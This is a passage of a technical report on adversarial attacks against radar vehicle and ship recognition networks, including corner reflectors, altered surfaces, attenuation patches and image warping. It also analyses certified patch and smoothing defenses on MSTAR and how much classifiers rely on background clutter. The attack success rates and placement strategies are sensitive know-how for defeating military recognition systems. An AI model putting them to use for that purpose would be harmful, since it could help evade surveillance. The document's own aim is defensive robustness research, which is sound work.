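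In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) later measured how much OTSA lowers accuracy. The table compares their figures for AConvNet, a small network designed for MSTAR, with those of Peng and colleagues. Each group trained its own version of the network, so small differences mean little.

| Accuracy of AConvNet | No attack | One center | Two centers | Three centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
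| Under OTSA | 97.3% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Under SMGAA | 98.1% | 39.6% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| Under SMGAA, after adversarial training | 97.4% | 80.8% | 62.5% | 46.3% |

Keeping the centers on the vehicle seems to weaken the attack only slightly. For the last row, Peng and colleagues trained the network on images that already contained adversarial centers. This helped against new centers, but accuracy under small changes to every pixel fell from 41.9% to 13.4%. Training against small changes to every pixel had the opposite effect and left accuracy under three centers at 10.9%. A defense tuned to one threat set may therefore not help against another, or may even weaken the model against it.

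*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* tries to detect the attack instead. It uses a Bayesian neural network to classify each image several times, each time with weights drawn at random from a learned distribution. If the results vary too much, the system raises an alarm. It caught 66% to 86% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 10% on clean images, and 81% to 92% at a rate of 20%. These false alarm rates are similar to the agreement rule's on ImageNet, but the Bayesian network offers no guarantee against a new attack.

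Peng and colleagues also tested LAVAN, an ordinary patch attack that writes arbitrary values into a square, which appears to have covered about 2% of the image. LAVAN fooled DenseNet-121 in 93.8% of cases but AConvNet in only 2.9%, while a single SMGAA scattering center fooled AConvNet in 60.4%. Patches are still not the weaker threat, because an attacker could copy nearly all of a scattering center's energy into a well-placed square. LAVAN must therefore have missed patches that work. A certificate has to cover those patches too, and LAVAN's low success rate on AConvNet is not evidence that it could.

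### One layout for every viewing direction

An attacker on the ground rarely knows which direction a radar will image from. *SAIPAS*, which first appeared in November 2025, searches for one arrangement of corner reflectors per vehicle type that works from all directions. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four can cover the full circle. Lemeire and colleagues simulate the echo of each reflector and pass it through the radar's image-formation process, which is more realistic than drawing a bright spot in the finished image.

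The table gives success rates against AConvNet on MSTAR. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical data in every row.

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing direction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | exact | up to 99.2% |
| One | within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| Three | none | 40.7% |
| Four | none | 69.1% |
| Four, arranged at random | none | 7.4% |
| Eight | none | 82.2% |

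The random arrangements rarely fooled the classifier, so the attack depends on where the bright points near a vehicle are placed. A real attacker might struggle to match the exact positions and orientations that the simulation assumes. Peng and colleagues found that SMGAA also remained effective only under fairly small changes, and that it was more sensitive to shifts in range than in azimuth.

The simulation also makes the attacker's task easier by ignoring rough surfaces, deviations from the planned flight path, and the possibility that the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, someone has to realign the reflectors. But the attacker may not need the exact classifier. The arrangements designed for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, although MobileNetV2 was harder to fool.

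### Altered surfaces, jammers and warped images

*SAR-PATT* (2024) changes the vehicle's surface instead of adding bright points. It alters the simulated echoes digitally, then traces them back to small triangular faces on a 3D model of the vehicle. It adjusts how strongly those faces scatter the pulse and regenerates the radar image with RaySAR, a ray-tracing simulator. Averaged over six networks, the attack succeeded 67.0% of the time for a jeep and 97.9% for a car.

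The paper describes these rates as "physical world" results, but they come from a simulator. It mentions absorbing materials and corner reflectors only as possible ways to carry out the attack. The images of the attacked vehicles are all simulated too, because these vehicles are three computer models that the researchers added to the real vehicles in MSTAR. The result is therefore weak evidence about measured images of real vehicles. The altered faces may also be spread over much of the vehicle's body, and the paper leaves grouping them more closely to future work.

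The attenuation patch in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, from April 2026, weakens a ship's echo. An ordinary patch replaces the pixels in P, whereas this one subtracts a pattern z of limited energy from them:

x′ = x − r ⊙ z.

Here r marks the pixels of P, as in the definition of the threat set A(x), and every such x′ belongs to that set.

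The test used 100 images from SAR-Ship-Dataset and the detector YOLOv5-M, which the attacker knew in full. The attenuation patch lowered mean average precision at 50% box overlap from 97.9% to 37.2%, while the best of three ordinary patches lowered it only to 64.0%. With the attenuation patch, the share of missed ships rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false detections rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. But the researchers placed the ordinary patches at random and took the attenuation patch's size and position from the labels that mark the ships, so much of its advantage may come from its size and placement.

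In practice, a jammer would have to produce the patch, which the paper discusses only as a possibility. This is difficult because the jammer's signal adds coherently to the ship's echo, so the jammer would need to know the echo's phase at each pixel, which a magnitude image doesn't contain.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) bends the whole image slightly. It divides an MSTAR image into a 3-by-3 grid, shifts a control point in each cell and stretches the image smoothly to match. The points in the background may move farther than the one on the vehicle, so the vehicle still looks normal. When the attacker knew the classifier, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average across eight networks, ranging from 70.6% to 85.9%. Adversarial training reduced its success rate against one network from 81.7% to 63.0%, while randomized smoothing reduced it only to 79.7%.

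Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out this attack physically "remains challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming, which imitates real echoes, as a possible route. The jammer would have to cancel the ground's echoes and add shifted copies of them, which seems much harder than adding a few bright points.

Other digital attacks make small changes across an image. Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, balance such changes against their visibility and report that accuracy fell to 28.8% in tests on MSTAR and a second radar dataset. No physical object would produce exactly these patterns, but a jammer could cause a weak change over a wide area, because the radar can't focus a signal that doesn't match any point's phase history.

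### Which attacks fit inside one patch

The bounds in this part follow from the proofs and are not published results. They leave out sidelobes and any rescaling of the chip.

| Attack | Change in a single image | Does a one-patch threat set include it? |
|---|---|---|
| SMGAA or OTSA, one center | one region | yes |
| SMGAA or OTSA, two or three centers | several separated points | only if P encloses all of them |
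| SAIPAS, four reflectors | usually one region | usually yes |
| SAIPAS, eight reflectors | several separated points | only if P encloses all the visible ones |
| SAR-PATT | many points on the vehicle | only if P encloses all the altered parts |
| Metasurfaces | one region, several points or a wide spread | depends on how they alter the echo |
| Attenuation patch | one region placed on a ship | yes, if P is large enough |
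| Unfocused jamming, or small digital changes to every pixel | low-energy change over a wide area | no |
| SRAW | deformation of the whole image | no |

Metasurfaces are hard to classify because they can change the phase of an echo from pulse to pulse. Like the antenna vibration described earlier, these phase changes can create ghost targets away from the metasurface's position.

For the other passive attacks, the size condition is easier to state for radar than for a thermal camera, because SAR resolution doesn't depend directly on distance and an object covers about the same number of pixels near or far. In an MSTAR chip, the usual 2% patch is 18 pixels wide, or 3.6 meters on the ground. One small reflector fits easily inside it, but two scattering centers at opposite ends of a 7-meter vehicle don't, because the vehicle is 35 pixels long.

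A patch that could enclose a 7-by-3.5-meter vehicle at any angle would measure about 39 by 39 pixels, or 9% of the chip, and would meet the size condition for OTSA and SAR-PATT. But a mask that hides this patch also hides the vehicle, leaving the classifier only the ground and part of the radar shadow. The attenuation patch raises the same problem if it covers a whole ship. Detector certificates also wouldn't cover the false boxes that this attack adds.

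In the SAIPAS example that Lemeire and colleagues show, four reflectors are spread over about 2 by 6 meters, or 10 by 30 pixels. SAIPAS is easier to cover than this layout suggests, because the threat set concerns one image at a time and only one of the four reflectors faces the radar in most images. With eight reflectors, at least two are visible from every direction, so the defender generally needs a certificate against two or more patches.

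Ablation certificates can handle a few separated scattering centers, because only the number of bands they touch matters. If the bright core of each center is 7 pixels wide, as estimated earlier from SMGAA's energy figures, and the bands are 11 pixels wide, each center touches at most 17 of the 128 bands.

| Separate centers | Bands touched at most | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17 | more than 34 |
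| Two | 34 | more than 68 |
| Three | 51 | more than 102 |
| Four | 68 | more than 136, which is impossible |

A defender who planned for one 18-pixel patch and required a lead of more than 56 votes would be protected against one center but not always against two. Two centers affect fewer bands when they share columns, so an attacker gains most by spreading them across different columns.

Masking works less well against separated points. With six positions per axis, PatchCleanser would need masks 27 pixels wide to hide a 7-pixel core. Against two such points, the classifier must give the right label under every set of four masks, and four neighboring masks can hide a 48-by-48-pixel square in the middle of the chip, which covers the whole vehicle. Masks 10 pixels wide would always leave at least a third of the vehicle visible, but they require 961 positions and about 35 billion sets of four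 for each image. A certified alarm requires only pairs of these masks, about 461,000 in all, and every pair leaves roughly two thirds of the vehicle visible.

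## Whether a masked radar classifier recognizes the vehicle or its background

PatchCleanser's masks for the usual 2% patch are so large that two of them can hide the whole vehicle in an MSTAR chip. A network may still pass the two-mask check, because the ground around a vehicle in MSTAR is often enough to identify it. The sufficiency condition can therefore hold while the relevance condition fails.

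### Double masking on an MSTAR chip

The calculations in this part follow from the masking and ablation proofs and are not published results. They assume that the attack changes nothing outside the patch. For a 128-pixel chip, an 18-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the stride and the mask width are

s = ⌈(128 − 18 + 1) / 6⌉ = 19 and m = 18 + 19 − 1 = 36.

The masks start at pixels 0, 19, 38, 57, 76 and 92. At 0.2 meters per pixel, a tank hull 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide measures about 35 by 18 pixels. If it lies sideways in the middle of the chip, it fills columns 47 to 81 and rows 55 to 72.

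The mask that starts at row and column 38 hides all but the last eight columns of the hull, and it would hide the whole hull if the tank stood 1.6 meters farther left. The two-mask check adds the mask that starts at column 57, and together the two hide columns 38 to 92. That is wide enough to cover a 10-meter vehicle, about the longest in MSTAR. Two masks offset diagonally hide all of a tank at 45 degrees, and at other angles at most a sliver of the hull stays visible.

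The chip can be certified only if the classifier still labels the tank correctly when two masks placed side by side hide it completely. These masks cover only 12% of the chip, so most of the grass and much of the radar shadow remain visible.

Even with more, smaller masks, two masks side by side could still hide the whole hull. Each mask must be at least as wide as the patch, which is 18 pixels, so two would cover at least 36 by 18 pixels. A full set of masks of this minimum size would have 12,321 positions and about 76 million pairs.

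Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, say that certification is impossible when a mask completely hides the object. This is true only if the surroundings don't reveal the label. Suppose chips x_A and x_B show different vehicles on the same ground and differ only under masks m₀ and m₁. Then

x_A ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁ = x_B ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁,

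so the classifier gives both the same label, and at most one of the two chips can pass the check. If each of ten vehicle types stood in turn on the same piece of ground and all cast the same shadow, certified accuracy could not exceed 10%. Anything above that has to come from the shadow, from stray echoes outside the masks, or from ground that differs between classes.

Ablation has a milder form of the same problem. With 11-pixel bands, the correct label must lead by more than 56 votes, so it needs at least 57. The sideways tank appears in only 45 bands. If azimuth runs horizontally, the shadow falls in the same columns as the tank, so at least 12 votes must come from bands that contain only ground. If the tank points toward the radar, it appears in 28 bands, and at least 29 votes must come from bands of bare ground.

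### What a network can learn from the ground alone

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much class information the ground contains. The study trained separate networks on full chips, on chips with a square around the vehicle set to zero, and on chips with everything outside such a square set to zero. Each network was tested with the same kind of masking used in its training. The main network was a ConvNeXt-Small pretrained on photographs.

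The study also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set of radar chips showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. In one standard test, the training and test chips come from the same scenes. In another, the network is trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes. SARATR-X, the second network in the table, is a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Each figure is an average over three runs.

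| Test | Network | Full chip | Vehicle removed | Only the square around the vehicle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| MSTAR | SARATR-X | 99.1% | 79.2% | not given | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ConvNeXt | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | SARATR-X | 91.3% | 67.5% | not given | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | ConvNeXt | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |
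| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | SARATR-X | 16.8% | 6.0% | 26.1% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR was measured with a 96-by-96-pixel square hidden, which left only a frame 16 pixels wide. A tall vehicle's shadow can reach that frame, but it probably explains little of the result, because accuracy rose only to 74.9% when the hidden square was 64 pixels wide and much more of the shadow was visible. Shaya concludes that the class information is spread through the clutter. A small network trained from scratch also reached 61.8% from the 16-pixel frame, so the effect doesn't depend on a large pretrained model.

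On ATRNet-STAR, the vehicle's position in the chip explains little of the classifier's accuracy, since a network given only the outline of the mask scored just 5.2%. The random split between training and test chips may explain more. Chips of one vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly identical, so the classifier may have been trained on almost the same piece of ground.

In new scenes, removing the ground outside a square around the vehicle raised the network's accuracy by 8 points, with gains in all three scenes. The network trained on backgrounds alone was 75.6% accurate in its training scenes but only 6.9% accurate in the new ones.

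The "only the square" column overstates what the vehicle contributes. On ATRNet-STAR the square is 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, so more than two thirds of the square is typically ground or shadow. On MSTAR the square is 64 pixels wide and has more than six times the area of the example tank.

SARATR-X may be a weaker choice than ConvNeXt for a masking defense, because it seems to draw more on the background. With the vehicle removed, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, while their accuracy on full chips was almost the same. SARATR-X was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, and Shaya suggests that this may teach it terrain texture especially well, but did not test the idea. The ranking of the two networks in new scenes is weaker evidence, since the official ATRNet-STAR benchmark ranks them in the opposite order.

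The same study also varied the radar's depression angle, the angle at which it looks down. With a fixed amount of training data, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another test, all but a few vehicle types had training images at the test angle. At a 45-degree gap, the network recognized only 9.0% of the images of those few types and misclassified 89.5% as types it had seen at that angle. A patch certificate does not cover a new scene or angle, because its threat set includes only changes to the pixels of one given image.

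### Earlier evidence on MSTAR

Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared between MSTAR's training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. They also cut out the vehicles along their outlines and reached 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone. This is better evidence that the vehicle contains enough information to classify it than a result from a large square. A survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), lists the correlated backgrounds among MSTAR's major deficiencies.

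In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) trained a network on full chips and blacked out regions only in testing. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter. With only the clutter visible, accuracy was 23% overall, but 97% for the ZIL-131 truck and 70% for the BTR-70 carrier. The truck figure may be misleading, since Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network chose this class whenever it was uncertain.

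The gap between their 23% and Shaya's 73.3% probably comes largely from training, although the networks differ too. When a network has been trained only on full chips, blacking out the vehicle both removes information and adds a black shape that wasn't in the training data. The network's low score therefore doesn't show that the clutter contains little class information.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured each region's contribution with Shapley values, which average the change in the correct class's score when a region is added to each combination of the other regions. Across eight networks, background clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the total, with the highest share in a smaller version of ConvNeXt.

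Li and colleagues also found one cause of the classifiers' reliance on clutter. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between classes, and it follows a similar pattern in the training and test images. When they randomized this ratio, the contribution of clutter fell, but networks with many parameters still relied on the texture of the ground.

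### Training with masks can teach the background

PatchCleanser gains much of its certified accuracy from training on masked images. Xiang and colleagues placed two masks of 128 by 128 pixels at random positions on each 224-pixel training image. For a ResNet, this raised certified accuracy against a patch covering 2.4% of the image from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.9% to 65.3% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. The gain was much smaller for a vision transformer on ImageNet, from 59.4% to 62.1%. Even so, a defender with a radar classifier would have good reason to try this training.

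On MSTAR, training with masks could have the unwanted effect of teaching the network to identify a tank from its shadow and the ground. Scaled from the sizes above to a 128-pixel chip, the training masks would be 73 pixels wide. This report estimates that if both masks must lie fully inside the chip, at least one hides the sideways tank in about nine out of ten training images. If they may extend past the edge, the share is about a quarter. In these images, training rewards the network for naming the hidden tank, which it can do only by using the shadow and the ground.

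Saha and colleagues improve on random masks with Greedy Cutout. They try every mask on a training image, keep the one that gives the classifier the highest loss, choose a second mask the same way, and train the classifier on the masked image. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. On MSTAR, the highest-loss masks would often be those that hide the vehicle, so this method could make a network rely on the background even more than random masks do, but nobody has published a test of this.

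Shaya's networks, which always saw the same kind of mask in training and testing, show how much a masked-image classifier could rely on the background. The comparison is inexact because such a classifier also sees many chips with a visible vehicle, from which it can learn the vehicle's features. But it must give the right label under every pair of masks, including pairs that hide the whole vehicle.

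### Zero fill and radar shadow

PatchCleanser sets hidden pixels to zero. In a radar image, the resulting black square resembles a vehicle's shadow, whereas in a photograph it looks artificial. A 36-pixel mask is about as long as the shadow of a 2-meter-high vehicle at MSTAR's test angle. If the mask touches the end of that shadow, the vehicle can appear almost twice as tall.

The shadow's shape contains information about the vehicle's height and outline. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% accuracy from the shadow alone. Belloni and colleagues found that their network recognized 80% of the D7 bulldozers from the shadow alone, but averaged only 16% over all classes. Hiding the shadow lowered the network's overall accuracy to 65%, a smaller loss than from hiding the vehicle or the clutter. They point out that this comparison favors the shadow test because the black mask replaces an area that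 was already dark.

They suggest filling hidden areas with values that follow the clutter's distribution. Li and colleagues likewise used weak random noise to avoid confusion with shadow. A masking certificate can use either, as long as the fill doesn't depend on the hidden pixels. The noise pattern should also be fixed for each mask, because new noise on each run would make the clean and attacked images differ under the same mask. With clutter-like fill, however, a mask over the shadow makes the ground look fully lit, as though the vehicle cast no shadow there.

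### What a valid certificate could be about

The argument about MSTAR has four steps:

1. PatchCleanser certifies a chip only if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks.
2. When a tank is in the middle of the chip, one of these pairs hides its hull, apart from a thin sliver at some angles.
3. Under that pair, the classifier has to rely almost entirely on the shadow, stray echoes and the ground.
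4. In MSTAR, a network trained on the ground alone can name the vehicle in about three chips out of four.

A network that hardly uses the vehicle could therefore have high certified accuracy on MSTAR. The exact figure is unknown, because 73.3% is the accuracy under a single fixed mask and a certificate requires the right label under all 666 mask pairs. Every certificate would still be valid, since no 18-pixel patch could change the label. But the network would have inferred that label from the grass, so the certificate would give no reason to expect the right answer when the same tank stood somewhere else.

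Zhang and colleagues use the term "negative robustness" for this kind of effect, in which a network appears to resist attacks because it relies on the background instead of the target. A certificate can't show whether robustness comes from this or from recognizing the target. If the network relies on the background, an attack on the vehicle fails, but swapping the vehicle for another type might also leave the label unchanged.

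### Three controls for certified accuracy

Shaya recommends that radar studies report accuracy for the background alone and for the target alone. The same controls can apply to certified accuracy. The versions below are proposals based on that advice and the masking proof.

To measure background-only certified accuracy, the tester removes the vehicle from each test chip, runs the two-mask check on what remains, and scores the result against the vehicle's label. Removing a fixed square is better than cutting along the vehicle's outline, which would reveal its shape. Accuracy far above chance shows that the certificates depend on the vehicle's surroundings. Running the test with and without the shadow separates its effect from that of the rest of the background. A low score is harder to interpret because the large square itself may cause errors, as in the experiment by Belloni and colleagues.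 Training a second network on vehicle-free chips would show how well the background alone predicts the label.

Target-only certified accuracy is certified accuracy on chips that show only the vehicle. When a pair of 36-pixel masks hides the vehicle, every chip becomes the same blank image, so the classifier can pass the check for only one class, regardless of what it has learned. The control is informative when the masks are small enough to leave part of every vehicle visible. It also requires accurate vehicle outlines, but according to Li and colleagues, the standard outlines for MSTAR come from 3D models and don't always match the radar image.

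The most direct test is to measure certified accuracy when the scene changes. ATRNet-STAR already has a split by scene, but accuracy on full chips is 22.8%, so there may be few correct predictions to certify. For MSTAR, *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes 100 separate clutter images of 1,700 by 1,400 pixels, with the same resolution as the vehicle chips and nearly the same viewing angle as the usual test set. A tester could place each vehicle and its shadow on several of these backgrounds. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the test clutter lowered ordinary accuracy to 50–60%. Visible seams between the vehicle and the new background could cause part of such a loss, so results from real new scenes are stronger evidence.

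Attribution maps, which color the pixels that seem to influence a network's answer, are a weaker check than removing a region and measuring the result, which tests the region's influence more directly. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) used such maps and found that adversarial training shifted attention from the background to the target. That training used small changes to every pixel, not masks, so the finding doesn't contradict the concern about masked training. The maps can also mislead. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, cite research in which some widely used maps did not depend on the network's parameters at all.

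### Whether background counts as evidence

Human analysts use context too. A ship is more likely at a pier than in a field, and fresh tracks may suggest a tracked vehicle. A network can legitimately use such clues, and a defender might reasonably accept certificates that depend partly on them.

The background clues in these datasets are incidental to the vehicle. A T-72 in MSTAR could have stood in grass of a different height or moisture. Useful context should also help in new places, but on ATRNet-STAR the background network scored 6.9% in new scenes, barely above the 5.2% that a network reached from the mask outline alone. If a classifier relies on the ground, a vehicle's crew can defeat it without a patch by parking in another field.

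It is more reasonable to count the shadow as evidence, because its shape depends on the vehicle. *IRASNet* (2024) trains a network to suppress clutter while keeping features of the target and its shadow. It reports that the network relied less on clutter than earlier methods did. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) also separates target and background features, and reports a 2% gain in accuracy over other advanced methods.

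These methods should make a radar classifier more trustworthy, but they could lower its certified accuracy. When two masks hide the vehicle, a network that ignores clutter can use only the shadow and stray echoes, and other pairs of masks hide part of the shadow as well. Against a 2% patch on MSTAR, a defender may therefore have to choose between many certificates that depend on the ground and few that don't. This tradeoff is less severe for a smaller threat set, such as the single 7-pixel reflector core considered earlier, because the masks can be small enough to leave most of the vehicle visible.

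## Guarantees for changes that spread beyond one region

A mask can cover the bright core of a reflector's echo, but the sidelobes stay visible, and the masking proof does not account for them. Randomized smoothing allows every pixel to change as long as the total change is small, so its proof covers the sidelobes but not the core.

### Randomized smoothing

Proofs of this kind measure a change δ by its norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the label that f gives most often.

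Suppose f gives the top label with probability p, which is more than one half. Then g returns the same label for every change with a norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09 means that 99.9% of a normal distribution lies below 3.09 standard deviations. (A sharper version of the formula also uses the probability of the second most likely label.)

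The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with p. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images. The classifier that suffers most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for it the probability of the top label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all the defender knows about f.

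The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. The defender needs about 6,900 noisy copies, all given the same label, to establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.999.

On ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one black pixel white or change 100 pixels by 25 gray levels each.

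### One reflector against the certified radius

With σ = 0.002 and p = 0.999, the radius is 0.002 × 3.09 ≈ 0.006. An attacker could reach this radius by changing a single pixel by less than two gray levels.

Radar attacks are far larger. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the scatterers that Peng and colleagues added to 88-by-88-pixel chips had an average norm of 2.87 for one scatterer and 3.58 for three. The norm for one scatterer is more than 460 times the radius. For the radius to reach 2.87 with p = 0.999, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.93, almost the full range from black to white.

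Brignac, Tian and colleagues compared their own defense with noise smoothing on MSTAR in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*. They describe a test set of 500 chips, 50 for each vehicle type. The table reports accuracy but not certified accuracy. The PGD attack changes every pixel slightly, here by up to 0.005.

| Attack | No defense | Noise, σ = 0.002 | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Ten generated views |
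|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 99.45% | 28.91% | 94.72% |
| One OTSA scatterer | 59.19% | 62.91% | 14.18% | 90.90% |
| Two OTSA scatterers | 33.54% | 33.82% | 9.09% | 88.00% |
| Three OTSA scatterers | 30.51% | 27.64% | 7.09% | 85.63% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.91% | 94.18% |

Noise with σ = 0.002 seems to have had no effect on the three-scatterer attack. The percentages don't fit a total of 500 chips. Under attack, the scores match whole numbers of chips if the total is 495 without a defense and 550 with one. The classifier would then have been right on 151 chips without a defense and 152 with noise.

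The collapse at σ = 0.01 probably has more to do with the classifier than with radar. Randomized smoothing is meant for classifiers that already work well under noise, but Brignac and colleagues applied it to a pretrained one. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used noise 25 to 100 times as strong and still classified 44% to 67% of clean images correctly. Radar chips do pose their own difficulty because most of their pixels are very dark. If a vehicle's brightest point has a value of 1 and the clutter's amplitude is one-fiftieth of that, noise of 0.02 is as strong as the clutter.

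Work on other radio signals offers little guidance. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies randomized smoothing to classifying the modulation of radio signals, and argues that plain noise does not account for the structure of such signals.

### Voting over generated views

Brignac and colleagues replace the noise with changes of viewpoint. Their model builds a three-dimensional set of features from a chip and its viewing angles, then generates the chip that a radar might record from another direction. The defense draws the new directions at random, classifies each generated chip and returns the most common label. Even a single view gave the right label for 75.27% of chips under the three-scatterer attack.

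The paper proves no bound for this defense, and a majority vote does not provide one. Masking and ablation proofs both rely on the attack leaving some inputs unchanged. Here the model generates every view from the attacked chip, so a reflector can influence all ten votes.

The randomized smoothing theorem doesn't provide the missing guarantee either. It depends on adding noise to the input, which makes the noisy versions of two similar images overlap. Random viewing directions don't ensure this overlap, because the generator could produce completely different sets of views from two slightly different chips.

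The high scores are good evidence that views from other directions disrupt attacks designed for the classifier alone. The experiments don't establish how the defense would fare against an informed attacker who optimizes against all of it, including the generator. The researchers left such attacks to future work, along with the question of how a disturbance passes through the generator.

Two routes to a proof seem possible, both derived here rather than taken from published work. The first is to bound how much an attack can affect the generator. Suppose no permitted attack can change the probability of any set of generated views by more than τ. Each label's probability then changes by at most τ, so an attack cannot change the top label if it leads every other label by more than 2τ. The hard part is finding a useful τ for a diffusion model.

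The second route is to add Gaussian noise to the chip before it enters the generator. The theorem holds for any function f, including a random one, so the generator and the classifier together can serve as f. The radius is still σ · Φ⁻¹(p), but the generator might tolerate more noise than the classifier does. This would take a lot of computation, since each of the 6,900 samples would need a newly generated chip.

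Smoothing over semantic variations can give provable robustness. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports 84.27% certified pixel accuracy for labeling the parts of face images at σ = 0.5, compared with 26.87% for ordinary noise. However, its guarantee concerns semantic variation, and such a model may not have learned a variation like a metal reflector bolted to a tank.

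### A region plus leakage

Smoothing fails against a whole reflector because the bright core makes up nearly all of the perturbation's norm. A mask can hide the core, so that smoothing only has to cover the sidelobes. The guarantee in this part is derived by combining the two proofs and is not a published result.

Let the attacker change the pixels inside a region P arbitrarily and the pixels outside it by a leakage e of norm at most r. The defender runs PatchCleanser as before, but with a smoothed classifier g in place of f. A clean image x with true label y receives a certificate if, for all masks m₀ and m₁ in M,

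g(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y, with a certified radius greater than r.

Under any pair of masks in which at least one hides P, the attacked and clean images differ only by the visible part of e. The norm of that part is at most r, because hiding pixels can't increase a norm. The radius is greater than r, so g gives the masked attacked image the label y.

The double-masking proof uses no other fact about the masked images, so its three cases still apply unchanged. The masked images x′ ⊙ m and x ⊙ m are now only approximately equal, and the radius accounts for the difference.

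The same idea can work for ablation. The defender smooths the classifier for each band, and a band outside P keeps its vote if its certified radius exceeds r. The defender counts all other bands as touched.

The first test uses the sidelobe example, with a reflector of peak value 1 at the center of an 18-pixel patch in a 128-pixel chip, 1.5 pixels per resolution cell, and a fixed brightness scale. An added echo can change a pixel's magnitude by no more than the echo's amplitude there, so the leakage is at most the norm of the sidelobes outside the patch, whatever their phases. The last column assumes p = 0.999.

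| Weighting of the radar data | Leakage outside the patch | Noise σ needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Taylor window, 35 dB | 0.07 | 0.024 |
| Hann window | 0.004 | 0.0014 |

With the Taylor window, this reflector's entire echo has a norm of about 1.9, so masking the core reduces the norm the noise must cover by a factor of about 25. The radius of 0.006 from σ = 0.002 is still about twelve times too small. A radius of 0.5 would be ample, and Cohen and colleagues certified it for about half of their ImageNet photographs. Those photographs were unmasked, though, and a radar classifier would have to reach such a radius under every pair of masks.

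A Hann window tapers the data to zero at the edges of the recorded band, so its sidelobes fade much faster than the Taylor window's. By the ideal formula, even σ = 0.002 would then be enough, but resolution becomes about 21% coarser, or roughly 0.36 meters instead of 0.3.

The defender could make this change on existing MSTAR chips, which contain complex values. *Target Oriented High Resolution SAR Image Formation via Semantic Information Guided Regularizations* (2017) describes the first half of the procedure, which is to transform the chip to the frequency domain, strip the zero padding and divide by the Taylor window recorded in the file header. It reports that each 128-pixel row was formed from 100 samples, compared with 85 in Peng and colleagues' settings. With 100 samples, the first two leakages in the table would drop to about 0.20 and 0.06.

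A real radar would leak more than the Hann figure. A 3-degree phase ripple creates a pair of ghosts with a norm of about 0.08 if both fall outside the patch, twenty times the leakage from the Hann sidelobes. The quality of the hardware would therefore determine r, which has to be measured on the actual radar. Leakage also grows in proportion to the strength of the reflector, so this certificate covers only reflectors up to a stated strength, whereas an ordinary patch certificate needs no limit on brightness.

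Masks are as much of an obstacle as before, because two of them can hide the vehicle and leave only the ground and the shadow. The noise may make certificates rarer but more meaningful here. If the clutter has a fiftieth of the peak amplitude, as in the earlier example, noise with σ = 0.024 is about 1.2 times as strong as the clutter. This noise would obscure some of the grass texture that lets a network identify a hidden vehicle.

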